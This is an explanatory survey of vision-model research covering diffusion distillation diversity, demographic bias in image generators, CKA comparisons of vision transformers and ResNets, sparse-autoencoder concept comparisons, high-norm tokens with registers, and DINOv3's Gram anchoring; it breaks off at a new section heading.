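Many fast generators come from distillation, which trains a student model to do in a few steps what its teacher does in dozens. To show the student's loss of variety, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, generated 256 images of "a photo of a pink car" with a teacher and its student, then mapped how much each pixel varied across the images. The student's map showed less variation.

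Tests that use one image per prompt can hide this loss. Wang and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k images is correct. For a prompt whose images are each correct with probability q, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is then averaged over the prompts. Suppose a teacher succeeds 30% of the time on each of two prompts, while its student succeeds 80% of the time on one and never on the other. The student scores higher with one image per prompt (40% to 30%), but the teacher scores higher with ten (97% to 50%).

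All five student models in the study beat their teachers with one image per prompt, but the teachers overtook them within 256 images in 16 of 20 comparisons. The researchers trained students of the same teacher with different objectives and traced the difference to the objective. Training a student to match the teacher's distribution of finished images narrowed its range, while training it to follow the teacher's path from noise to image preserved more variety.

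In Gandikota and Bau's previews, distilled models settled the layout in the first step, while the original model took about 30% of its steps. This suggests that distilled models lose variety in the first step. Using the original model for only that step improved the distilled model's FID from 15.52 to 10.79, better than the original's 12.74, with almost no loss of speed.

### Who appears in generated images

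Generators can also show some groups of people far less often than others. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that didn't specify gender or skin tone. Both models overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people, but they differed sharply in the gender they showed by default. The outputs alone can't show whether the data or the training caused these patterns.

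Some older models have public training data, so researchers can compare the models' images with it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in almost 200 million image regions. About 42% of the regions were labeled as showing men and 35% as showing women. For many social categories, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in matching LAION-400M images with the share in images from Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion models had trained on LAION-5B, a larger, related collection in which *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) also found demographic biases.

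A straight-line fit to each category's share of the data explained about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated images. This is substantial evidence that the skew comes from the data, although only retraining on rebalanced data would test the cause directly. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because the data contained too few examples of many categories.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) shows that image generation settings, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling, can also strengthen or weaken a bias without any change to the trained model. An audit that uses only one combination of settings may therefore attribute a skew to the data or the weights when it comes partly from the sampling procedure.

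## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

By 2021, vision transformers could classify images about as accurately as the best convolutional networks, but the accuracy figures did not show whether the two architectures process images in the same way. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) compared the layers of two ResNets with those of four vision transformers (ViTs). Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and some only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. In a name such as ViT-L/16, the letter gives the model's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the number gives the width of its image patches in pixels.

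### Measuring the similarity of two layers

Two layers from different networks may have different numbers of units, and the units in one may not correspond to units in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for neural networks, avoids this problem by comparing how the two layers group the same images.

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other layer. After subtracting each unit's average, the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold a similarity score for every pair of images. Then

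CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums cover all pairs of images i and j. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose layer X has one unit, which separates cows from horses, and layer Y has a similar unit plus one that separates grass from sand:

```
                   X         Y
cow on grass       1       1   1
cow on sand        1       1  -1
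horse on grass    -1      -1   1
horse on sand     -1      -1  -1

K =  1  1 -1 -1       L =  2  0  0 -2
     1  1 -1 -1            0  2 -2  0
    -1 -1  1  1            0 -2  2  0
    -1 -1  1  1           -2  0  0  2
```

Multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries sum to 16 for K and 32 for L, so CKA is 16/√(16 × 32), or about 0.71. If Y had only the grass unit, CKA would be 0. Reordering a layer's units or doubling all its activations does not change CKA.

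Raghu and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of layers and drew the scores as a grid, with a row for each layer of one network, a column for each layer of the other, and brighter cells for higher scores. When both networks are the same, the scores on the diagonal are always 1. Bright squares along the diagonal with darker areas between them mean the network works in stages. An evenly bright grid means early and late layers group images in similar ways.

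### Differences between the layers

The ResNet grids had clear stages, with little similarity between low and high layers, while similarity in the ViT grids was much more uniform across layers. In a grid that compared the two architectures, roughly the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled the lowest quarter of the ViT's, so the ResNet took more layers to reach similar activations. The last third of the ViT's layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layer, probably because they mainly update the class token, the extra token used for the final classification.

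One possible reason for these differences is the distance over which the early layers can combine information. For each attention head, Raghu and colleagues averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it drew on, weighted by attention. For example, a head that gives a weight of 0.75 to a patch 16 pixels away and 0.25 to one 160 pixels away has a distance of 12 + 40 = 52 pixels. In the highest ViT layers, all heads attended across the whole image. In the lowest layers, some attended mainly to nearby patches and others across the whole image, a range that a ResNet's early layers can't cover.

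The researchers then compared groups of heads from the first ViT block with early ResNet layers. CKA similarity fell steadily as the heads' attention distance grew, which suggests that the long-range heads compute features that early ResNet layers lack.

Both architectures have skip connections, which add a layer's input z to its output f(z). The ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, which compares the size of the input with that of the update, was much higher in the ViT than in the ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the class token changed little while the patch tokens changed more, and in the second half this was reversed. To test whether skip connections caused the even grid, the researchers trained ViTs with the skip connections removed from one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This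 test is stronger evidence than the grids alone because it changed the network itself.

Finally, they compared tokens from the last block with patches of the original image. For a ResNet, they treated all the activations at one position in the feature maps as a token. Away from the image's edges, ViT tokens were most similar to the patch they started from, while ResNet tokens were about equally similar to patches over a wide area. Location information is useful for object detection, although the study did not train any detectors.

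This difference comes partly from how the networks classify images. ResNets average the activations from all positions before classifying, whereas a standard ViT uses its class token. When the researchers trained a ViT that averaged its patch tokens instead, these tokens were much less tied to their locations. An engineer who needs location information might therefore get some of it by changing only the last step of a network.

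### Locality that has to be learned

ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 models trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers. They also classified images much less accurately than the same models pretrained on JFT-300M. Simple classifiers trained on their middle-layer activations were about 30 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the JFT-300M models' activations.

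This finding depends on both architecture and dataset size, because a ResNet's filters are local on any dataset, while a ViT has to learn locality from its data. Model size also matters, since the smaller ViT-B/32 learned to attend locally from ImageNet alone and performed about as well as it did with the larger dataset.

The study also did not show that the lack of local attention caused the lower accuracy, since more data improves a model in many ways. Researchers could test this directly by forcing some heads of a large ViT to attend locally, training it on ImageNet alone, and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

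This led to the practical advice to use convolutional networks for small datasets and transformers for large ones. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how the original ViT overtook ResNets as the pretraining set grew. But *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) concluded that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. With equal data, differences can also disappear on smaller datasets. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on objects reduced to fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, not a significant difference.

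### Objections to CKA

According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard CKA score drifts towards 1 when units greatly outnumber images, even if the activations are random. A corrected version solves this. Raghu and colleagues approximated an unbiased version using 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, and batches as small as 128 gave essentially the same results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA, the version described here, is stable from about 10,000 images.

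The corrected version doesn't solve every problem. Researchers have shown that shifting the activations of a subset of images can change CKA substantially, and that it is possible to manipulate the score without changing what the network does. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, so it compares only scores in which the types match. The test of local and long-range heads meets this standard because it compares heads of one kind with the same ResNet layers. The low scores between the last ViT layers and all ResNet layers are harder to interpret.

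Two layers can also have a low score when they contain the same information. Suppose one layer has the cow unit and the grass unit from the example above, and another has the same units but with the grass unit three times as strong. Each layer can be computed exactly from the other, but their CKA is only 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a more general version of this and shows that a high linear CKA does imply high similarity on some other measures, so high scores are more informative than low ones.

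*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) defends CKA by citing a test with a known answer. When researchers train the same architecture twice from different random weights, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart in the other network. Linear CKA reliably finds these pairs, while several other measures do not. CKA can also expose a design fault. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* used it to show when extra depth becomes harmful.

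### Readable pictures from a vision transformer

CKA can show that two layers differ, but not what either responds to. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) set out to find what ViT layers respond to by adapting activation maximization, which had worked well for convolutional networks.

A ViT has a list of activations for each patch. The researchers defined a feature as one position in that list, for example the 50th number, and adjusted an image to raise the sum of that number over all patches. As with convolutional networks, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. At each of 400 steps, they made eight copies of the image with shifts, colour changes and added noise, and raised the feature's total over all the copies. A fine pattern that activates the feature only at one exact position adds little to this total.

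The choice of layer mattered more. Pictures made from queries, keys and values were mostly fine-grained noise. The readable ones came from the small network that transforms each token separately after attention. In ViT-B/16, this network expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then shrinks them again, and the researchers made their pictures from the expanded list. They suggest that each number in the shorter lists has to represent several features, but they did not test this.

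They displayed each picture with the photographs that activated the feature most and a map of where it was active. One picture looked like gravel. In a matching photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. The features progressed from edges and textures in early layers to parts and whole objects in later ones, as they do in convolutional networks.

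The maps kept their spatial detail until the last layer, where they became nearly uniform. To check this, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier, which had been trained on the class token, to each patch token. It was right for 75.8% of test images on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token. The last layer therefore seems to spread information about the whole image to every token.

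This conflicts with Raghu and colleagues' finding that tokens in the last block remain tied to their locations. Both findings could be partly right, since a token could resemble its own patch more than any other and still carry information about the image's class. But Raghu and colleagues also found that single patch tokens from a ViT-B/32 predicted the class poorly. The two teams' models were trained differently, so the last layer may behave differently in different ViTs.

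### Hiding the object or the background

Some ViT features responded only to backgrounds, such as grass and snow behind a wolf. To measure how well each architecture could classify images from the background alone, Ghiasi and colleagues hid everything inside or everything outside the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet. The table gives each network's top-5 accuracy on these images as a percentage of its accuracy on the full images.

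| Network | Background hidden | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.7% | 19.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 17.5% |

The ViTs did better in both tests. They got more from the background alone and lost less when it was missing. This helps when something blocks part of the picture, but it could be a weakness when the object is absent, as in the photographs of empty bird feeders.

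The researchers also removed fine detail from test images with a low-pass filter, which keeps only gradual changes in brightness and colour. This sharply reduced the accuracy of ResNets but affected the ViTs much less. The result suggests that ViTs would cope better with blurred images and that ResNets depend more on fine texture.

Neither result shows the effect of architecture alone. The masking test used images from ImageNet's training set, so some of the ViTs' advantage may come from memorizing those images better. The rectangular boxes also include some background, such as the snow at a wolf's feet. And ViTs often train on a larger dataset before ImageNet, which gives them more opportunity to learn which things usually appear together.

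Training methods had improved as well. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) notes that many studies compare older convolutional networks with ViTs trained by more advanced methods. It instead compares ViTs with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, using models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The comparison of 89 networks in the section on ImageNet also suggested that training data matters more than design.

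### Concepts that one model has and another lacks

Newer methods try to show what differs between two models as well as how much. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compared a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, both trained on ImageNet and about equally accurate. For each class, they split one model's activations into ten concepts and tried to predict each concept's strength from the other model's activations. If the prediction fails, the other model probably lacks the concept.

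For the class "barbell", the ResNet had a concept for hands lifting weights. When the concept's strength was predicted from the ViT's activations, the predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, so the ViT apparently had no such concept. To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers replaced a concept's true strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. For important concepts, poorer predictions changed the network's answers more. But comparing one pair of models can't show that ResNets in general learn the lifting concept and ViTs don't.

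Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three models by training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all of them. The models were DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. Each model i has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list z of 6,144 shared features, and its own decoder Dᵢ. At each training step, a program picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all three. It then reduces the total error

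Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − zDⱼ‖

where Aⱼ are the true activations of model j. This pushes the encoders to use the same feature for the same concept.

To find the features that belong to one model, the researchers counted how often each feature was active in each model and computed its entropy:

entropy = −(1/log 3) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is model i's share of the feature's activity. A feature scores 1 if its activity is split equally among all three models, 0.63 if it is split equally between two, and 0 if it is all in one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group scored around 0.6. Few scored below 0.2.

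Most of the features found only in DINOv2 responded to spatial properties, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, slopes in the background or the corners of box-shaped objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's training, in which it learns to match different views of the same image and fill in hidden patches. The features found only in SigLIP involved text, and some responded to both a picture of a thing and its written name.

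All three models are vision transformers, so this comparison is about training and data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, separated these two factors by training CLIP and an earlier version of DINO with the same architecture on the same images. CLIP still captured more about object categories and text, and DINO more about colours and styles. When connected to a language model, CLIP was better at questions that required reading, while DINO was slightly better at purely visual questions. The training objective alone can therefore produce differences like those between SigLIP and DINOv2.

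A feature's absence from the shared dictionary is weaker evidence than its presence. Only 26% of the shared features for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP closely matched a feature from an SAE trained on that model alone, so the results depend on how the dictionary was trained. The standard check on an SAE, how well it reconstructs the activations, can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variation among patch tokens in one version of DINOv2. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variation unexplained, but 34.3% of the variation outside that direction. Adding registers, extra tokens that absorb unusually large activations, nearly eliminated the gap between the two figures.

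Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, argue that dictionaries also tend to miss small differences, because people interpret each feature from its strongest examples, which may look the same in both models. Their method, RDX, looks directly for images that only one model groups together. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in models A and B, then compares the ranks:

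G = tanh(γ (rank in A − rank in B) / smaller rank)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives −100 before it is multiplied by γ, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. The method therefore gives the most weight to pairs of images that are close neighbours in one model but far apart in the other. It clusters these pairs and shows a grid of images from each cluster.

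When RDX was used to compare the two models on photographs of primates, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and gibbons with white fur on their chins, while the original DINO mixed them together. This suggests that DINOv2 would be better at telling similar species apart. However, in a test with maple trees, only some of the differences RDX found matched differences in classification.

*KODA* (Wu, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) searches for similar groups in models that process both images and text. It chooses a weight for each example so that the vector of weights, x, makes xᵀK_A x as large as possible while keeping xᵀK_B x below a small limit, where K_A and K_B are the two models' similarity tables. The earlier *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) analysed the difference K_A − K_B, which Wu and colleagues say can also pick up groups that both models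 share.

People may still struggle to interpret what these methods find. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested the features of six vision transformers with 377 participants. A model's features were easier to understand when they responded to small areas of the image and when the model broadly matched people in which things it treated as similar.

The successors of two of these models, DINOv3 and SigLIP2, still differ in how they handle location. *RADIO1D* (2026) reduced each patch's activations to three numbers and displayed them as red, green and blue. DINOv3's pictures had smooth areas of colour that followed fur or leaves, and CKA between its tokens was high for neighbouring patches. This fits the model's strong results on tasks that label every pixel.

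A few patches stood out from their surroundings in the visualizations of SigLIP2. When the researchers predicted an image's class from one token at a time, DINOv3 was more accurate on average, but three of SigLIP2's tokens were exceptionally accurate. These tokens apparently summarised the whole image, although each nominally represents one small patch.

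## Speckled attention maps in vision transformers

An attention map for a vision transformer's class token shows how strongly that token draws on each image patch. In the last layer of DINO, released in 2021, the map often highlights the main object. Its successor, DINOv2, performs very well at labelling pixels and estimating depth, but its attention maps have bright specks on empty background. It also works poorly with LOST, a method that locates objects without labels by comparing a model's patch activations.

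Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced both problems to a small number of tokens. They saw similar specks in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learned from labelled images. Of the models they examined, only DINO did not have them.

### Tokens with large norms

The researchers computed the norm (length) of each patch token's activation vector x at the end of the network, ‖x‖ = √(Σxᵢ²). In ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but a small separate group of tokens had norms several times higher. The researchers picked a cutoff of 150 by hand to separate the two groups. The 2.37% of tokens above the cutoff were the bright specks. DINO had no separate group of high-norm tokens.

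The high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of the 40-layer ViT-g. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes (Large, Huge and giant). An engineer who inspected a small DINOv2 model or an early checkpoint would therefore have missed them.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch's embedding, taken before any attention layer, with those of its four neighbours. The high-norm tokens tended to come from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, as in a plain background. They were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs usually show background.

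In the original DINOv2, the positions of the high-norm tokens also formed vertical stripes. The researchers linked the stripes to a training step that shrank a 16×16 grid of position embeddings to 7×7 without anti-aliasing. Adding anti-aliasing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with a normal patch token, a high-norm patch token and the class token.

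| Classifier's task | Normal token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing their patch's pixels, with an error of 25.23 versus 18.38 for normal tokens. They had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained a lot about the whole image. The pixels in a patch of empty sky don't show the type of an aircraft elsewhere in the picture, so that information must have reached the patch's token through attention.

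The researchers inferred that large models trained for long enough learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. This may help with classification, but it discards local information that other tasks need. The classifiers support only part of this explanation, because they show that the tokens contain information about the whole image but not that later layers use it.

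### Adding registers

If the model takes over patch tokens because it lacks spare ones for its own computations, adding spare tokens should stop this. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. Each register starts from a learned list of numbers, takes part in attention in every layer, and is discarded at the end. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 256 patch tokens and one class token, so four registers bring the total to 261 and add less than 2% to the computation.

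The researchers trained three kinds of model with and without registers. The segmentation score in the table measures how well predicted and true regions overlap when a linear classifier labels every pixel. The last column gives the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST drew a box that overlapped an object's true box by more than half. Each cell shows the result without registers, then with them.

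| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3% → 84.8% | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3% → 55.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% → 78.1% | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DeiT-III | 84.7% → 84.7% | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7% → 27.1% |

The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three models. Classification and segmentation changed little, while object discovery improved greatly in DINOv2 and DeiT-III. This difference makes sense because only a few patches were affected, and the object discovery method, LOST, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, so one unusual background patch can mislead it. Even with registers, DINOv2 did not match the original DINO's 61.9%.

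Object discovery got slightly worse in OpenCLIP, although its specks had disappeared too. For this model, the researchers ran LOST on the values from the attention layer, and maps of the values looked clean even without registers. The specks were visible in the queries and keys.

In a DINOv2 model with one register, the type of aircraft could be predicted from that register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in a model without registers. Normal patches contained about as much information about their position as they did without registers. The registers therefore seem to have taken over the role of the high-norm patches without changing the other patches much. A single register was enough to remove the visible specks.

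### The neurons that create the specks

Adding registers in this way requires retraining the model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by looking for the part of the network that creates the large norms.

The norms rose suddenly in the small network that transforms each token separately after attention, at layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and layer 17 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. Fewer than 10 of that layer's neurons in OpenCLIP, and fewer than 25 in DINOv2, had consistently large activations at the affected patches. The researchers found such neurons automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images, for this layer and earlier ones, and selecting the neurons with the highest averages.

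The researchers tested these neurons by choosing a patch, copying each neuron's highest activation to it, and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. The researchers could arrange the specks in a heart shape by choosing several patches. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons in OpenCLIP did not move the specks, even when they gave those neurons equally large activations. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons determine where the specks appear.

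The researchers then added an extra token of zeros and moved the activations to it. This "test-time register" needs no training. The table compares it with trained registers in DINOv2 ViT-L/14.

| DINOv2 version | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
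| Test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

The edit achieved most of the benefit of retraining. In OpenCLIP, it barely changed object discovery (from 30.8% to 30.9%), as with trained registers.

Another test used the attention maps to separate objects from background. The test-time register raised OpenCLIP's overlap score from 34.7 to 40.0. DINOv2 scored 38.3 originally, 38.9 with a test-time register and 33.9 with trained registers, so cleaner-looking maps did not always give a higher overlap score. Trained registers did, however, give DINOv2 the highest share of correctly labelled pixels.

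Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to hide misleading text from CLIP, which may misclassify a picture if the name of another object is written on it. In a test set of about 1,000 such pictures, the text misled CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the large norms onto the patches with text lowered the rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). This supports the finding that high-norm tokens lose the content of their own patch.

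### Memory or a constant

Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore depends on the large activations, but it may not use them as memory. Jiang and colleagues combined the largest values from DINOv2's four trained registers into one artificial token. This token's effect on the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the effect of all four registers, where 1 would mean the same direction. Jiang and colleagues suggest that registers may mainly hold large activations, although the remaining difference could reflect other functions.

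If this explanation is right, an attention bias might replace the registers. An attention bias is an extra key and value that the model learns once and uses for every image, so it can't store anything about a particular image.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared registers with an attention bias in models with 7 billion parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. ImageNet accuracy was 86.6% with four registers, 86.5% with the attention bias and 86.4% with neither. The registers removed the high-norm patches, but the attention bias left some. The small differences in accuracy give little support to the idea that the model needs registers as memory, but they don't rule it out, since the model may use the class token or the remaining high-norm patches instead.

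This experiment's segmentation results also differ from the earlier ones. The score was 53.0 with registers and 53.2 without, whereas Darcet and colleagues found that registers raised the score by 1.3 points in a smaller DINOv2 model. Training was short, and a benefit might have appeared later.

### Which vision transformers need registers

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated many of the original tests on more models. They confirmed the main results for DINOv2 ViT-g but found that several did not apply to all vision transformers.

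Model size alone did not predict the problem. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had no separate group of high-norm tokens, but OpenCLIP's base model did, and its norms were higher than those of the much larger OpenCLIP-H. This partly agrees with the original study, which found specks in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models and reported a minimum model size for specks only in DINOv2.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that specks in an attention map don't always match tokens with large norms. In DINOv2 ViT-L, some patches received very high attention although their final norms were ordinary. The choice of layer may explain part of this mismatch. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the largest norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they identified the high-norm tokens one layer earlier.

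Baxevanakis and colleagues compared what the tokens contain, defining high-norm tokens as the top 2% by norm in each model. They included two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT, which merge patches into coarser grids, much as a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on single tokens.

| Model | Position, normal | Position, top 2% | Image class, normal | Image class, top 2% |
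|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III ViT-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100.0% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

In ordinary vision transformers with a distinct group of high-norm tokens, those tokens predicted the image's class much better than normal ones did. They showed a clear loss of position information only in DINOv2, partly because even the normal tokens of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III contained little of it. DINOv2 ViT-S is a useful comparison because it has no real outliers, but a 2% cutoff still selects some tokens. Those tokens were hardly better than the rest at predicting the class.

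PVT-b2's high-norm tokens showed the opposite pattern, predicting position perfectly and the class less well. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the strong position information to the model's convolutions. But PVT-b2's final grid has only 7×7 tokens, so the top 2% amounts to about one token per image. If that token were always in the same place, a classifier could predict its position perfectly without learning anything about the other positions.

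Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the published DINOv2 models with registers were slightly more accurate on ImageNet at every size. The gain was 0.50 percentage points for the small model, 0.38 for the base, 0.68 for the large and 0.39 for the giant. Removing specks can't explain all of the improvement, because the small and base models had no high-norm tokens to remove and still gained about as much as the giant one. Jiang and colleagues point out that the versions with and without registers came from separate training runs, which can differ by chance.

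Registers add little computation, so engineers can include them in a new model as a precaution, but they should check an existing model's token norms and attention maps before retraining it. Researchers still don't know why some training methods produce high-norm tokens and others don't.

### Similarity maps that worsened during training

Siméoni and colleagues trained a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. Its patch norms stayed stable throughout training, but its patch activations still deteriorated in a way that measuring norms could not detect. Its ImageNet accuracy kept improving, while its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level.

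The researchers looked for the cause with similarity maps. They picked one patch and coloured every other patch by its cosine similarity to that patch, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding activations after scaling each patch's activation vector to length 1. At 200,000 steps, the maps were smooth, with high similarity only in the relevant area. From 600,000 steps onwards, more and more unrelated patches also had high similarity. The patch tokens had also become more similar to the class token, so they were losing information specific to their location.

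DINOv3 trains a student network to match a teacher, which is a running average of earlier versions of the student. One part of the training objective compares their outputs for whole images. Another, called iBOT, hides some patches from the student and has it predict the teacher's output for them. The researchers concluded that the image-level part increasingly dominated during long training.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a penalty for changing the similarities between patches:

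L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is a patch's activations in the student, scaled to length 1, and X_G is the same for an earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The two products are tables of the similarities between all pairs of patches, and L is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Suppose an image has two cow patches and one grass patch:

```
                cow 1     cow 2     grass
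Gram teacher    (1, 0)    (1, 0)    (0, 1)
student         (1, 0)    (1, 0)    (0.6, 0.8)
```

The similarity between each cow patch and the grass has risen from 0 to 0.6. Each of these two pairs appears twice in the table, so L = 4 × 0.6² = 1.44. If the student had (0, 1) for both cows and (1, 0) for the grass, L would be 0, because the similarities would be unchanged. The activations can therefore keep changing during training as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

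The researchers added the penalty after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. They got better results by feeding images to the Gram teacher at twice the usual resolution and then shrinking its activation maps, which smooths out irregular patches.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
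| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, as expected if the method works by restoring the similarities of an earlier, less degraded model. ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

With another object discovery program, TokenCut, the finished DINOv3 located objects in 66.1% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, compared with 55.6% for DINOv2 with registers and 61.1% for the best DINO model. DINOv3 was also much larger and was trained on more data, so Gram anchoring alone does not account for the difference.

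The researchers found another kind of outlier in DINOv3, where a few entries in the activation lists were very large in every patch. A map of norms does not show them because they raise the norms of all patches. Penalising these entries during training lowered performance, but removing them afterwards made little difference.

### What Gram anchoring restores

Other developers have adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumours, used it for the final 20,000 training steps. The Gram teacher was a checkpoint from before the model's patch activations began to deteriorate.

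In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gram anchoring also restores local detail. They trained ViT-B and ViT-L models on ImageNet and tested appearance and matching separately. For appearance, they used a linear model to predict a patch's colours, edges and textures from its token. For matching, they enlarged a small crop of an image and checked whether its patches were most similar to patches from the correct part of the original.

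In ViT-B, Gram anchoring raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%. Accuracy rose to 40.8% when the first Gram teacher came from a model trained without iBOT, the objective that predicts hidden patches. The maps' appearance changed little in either case.

For ViT-L, by contrast, standard Gram anchoring improved segmentation but made the model worse at tracking objects through a video. With a first Gram teacher trained without iBOT, colours and textures became easier to recover from the final layer, but matching accuracy fell. These models are far smaller than DINOv3, which may not show the same trade-offs. Still, the results show that an engineer who needs a model to match or track objects should test those abilities directly, even if the similarity maps look clean.

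## Tokens that language models never learned

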